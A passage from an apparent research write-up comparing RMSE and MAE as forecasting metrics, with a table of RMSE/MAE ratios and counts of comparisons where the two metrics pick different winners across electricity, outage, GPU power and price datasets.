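The ratio of RMSE to MAE explains part of the difference between these results. It is 1 when all errors have the same size, about 1.25 when they follow a normal distribution, and much higher when a few large errors dominate. The table gives the ratio for the winning models and the number of comparisons where MAE and squared error picked different winners.

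| Comparison | RMSE / MAE | Different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Total outages | 1.2–1.3 | 0 of 2 |
| Day-ahead prices, 2025 | 1.4 | 0 of 1 |
| Outages by cause, last two years | 1.2–2.0 | 5 of 8 |
| Household electricity | 1.6–2.0 | 4 of 4 |
| GPU power drops | 1.6–3.4 | 6 of 20 |
| Australian prices | 5.0–7.0 | 7 of 10 |

Changing the metric changes the winner in 22 of the 45 comparisons. This share shouldn't be read as an estimate for forecasting in general, because most of these studies deliberately used spiky data and some of the comparisons overlap. It also depends on how many models compete. The GPU comparison had only two models, while the household benchmark had up to 14, which left more chances for a close rival to take first place.

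The ratio is also only a rough guide. In some of the outage results, the winner changed at low ratios, probably because the methods were nearly tied and there were few test months. Three of the Australian comparisons kept the same winner despite high ratios.

A better test would group a large collection of series by how spiky they are and how often they are zero. Within each group, researchers could count how often the winner changes and measure how much accuracy a user loses by choosing the winner on the wrong metric. In the Tasmanian example, a user who wanted the lowest MAE but chose by RMSE would lose 17 percent, while one who wanted the lowest RMSE but chose by MAE would lose only 0.6 percent. For the 2025 day-ahead prices, neither user would lose anything.
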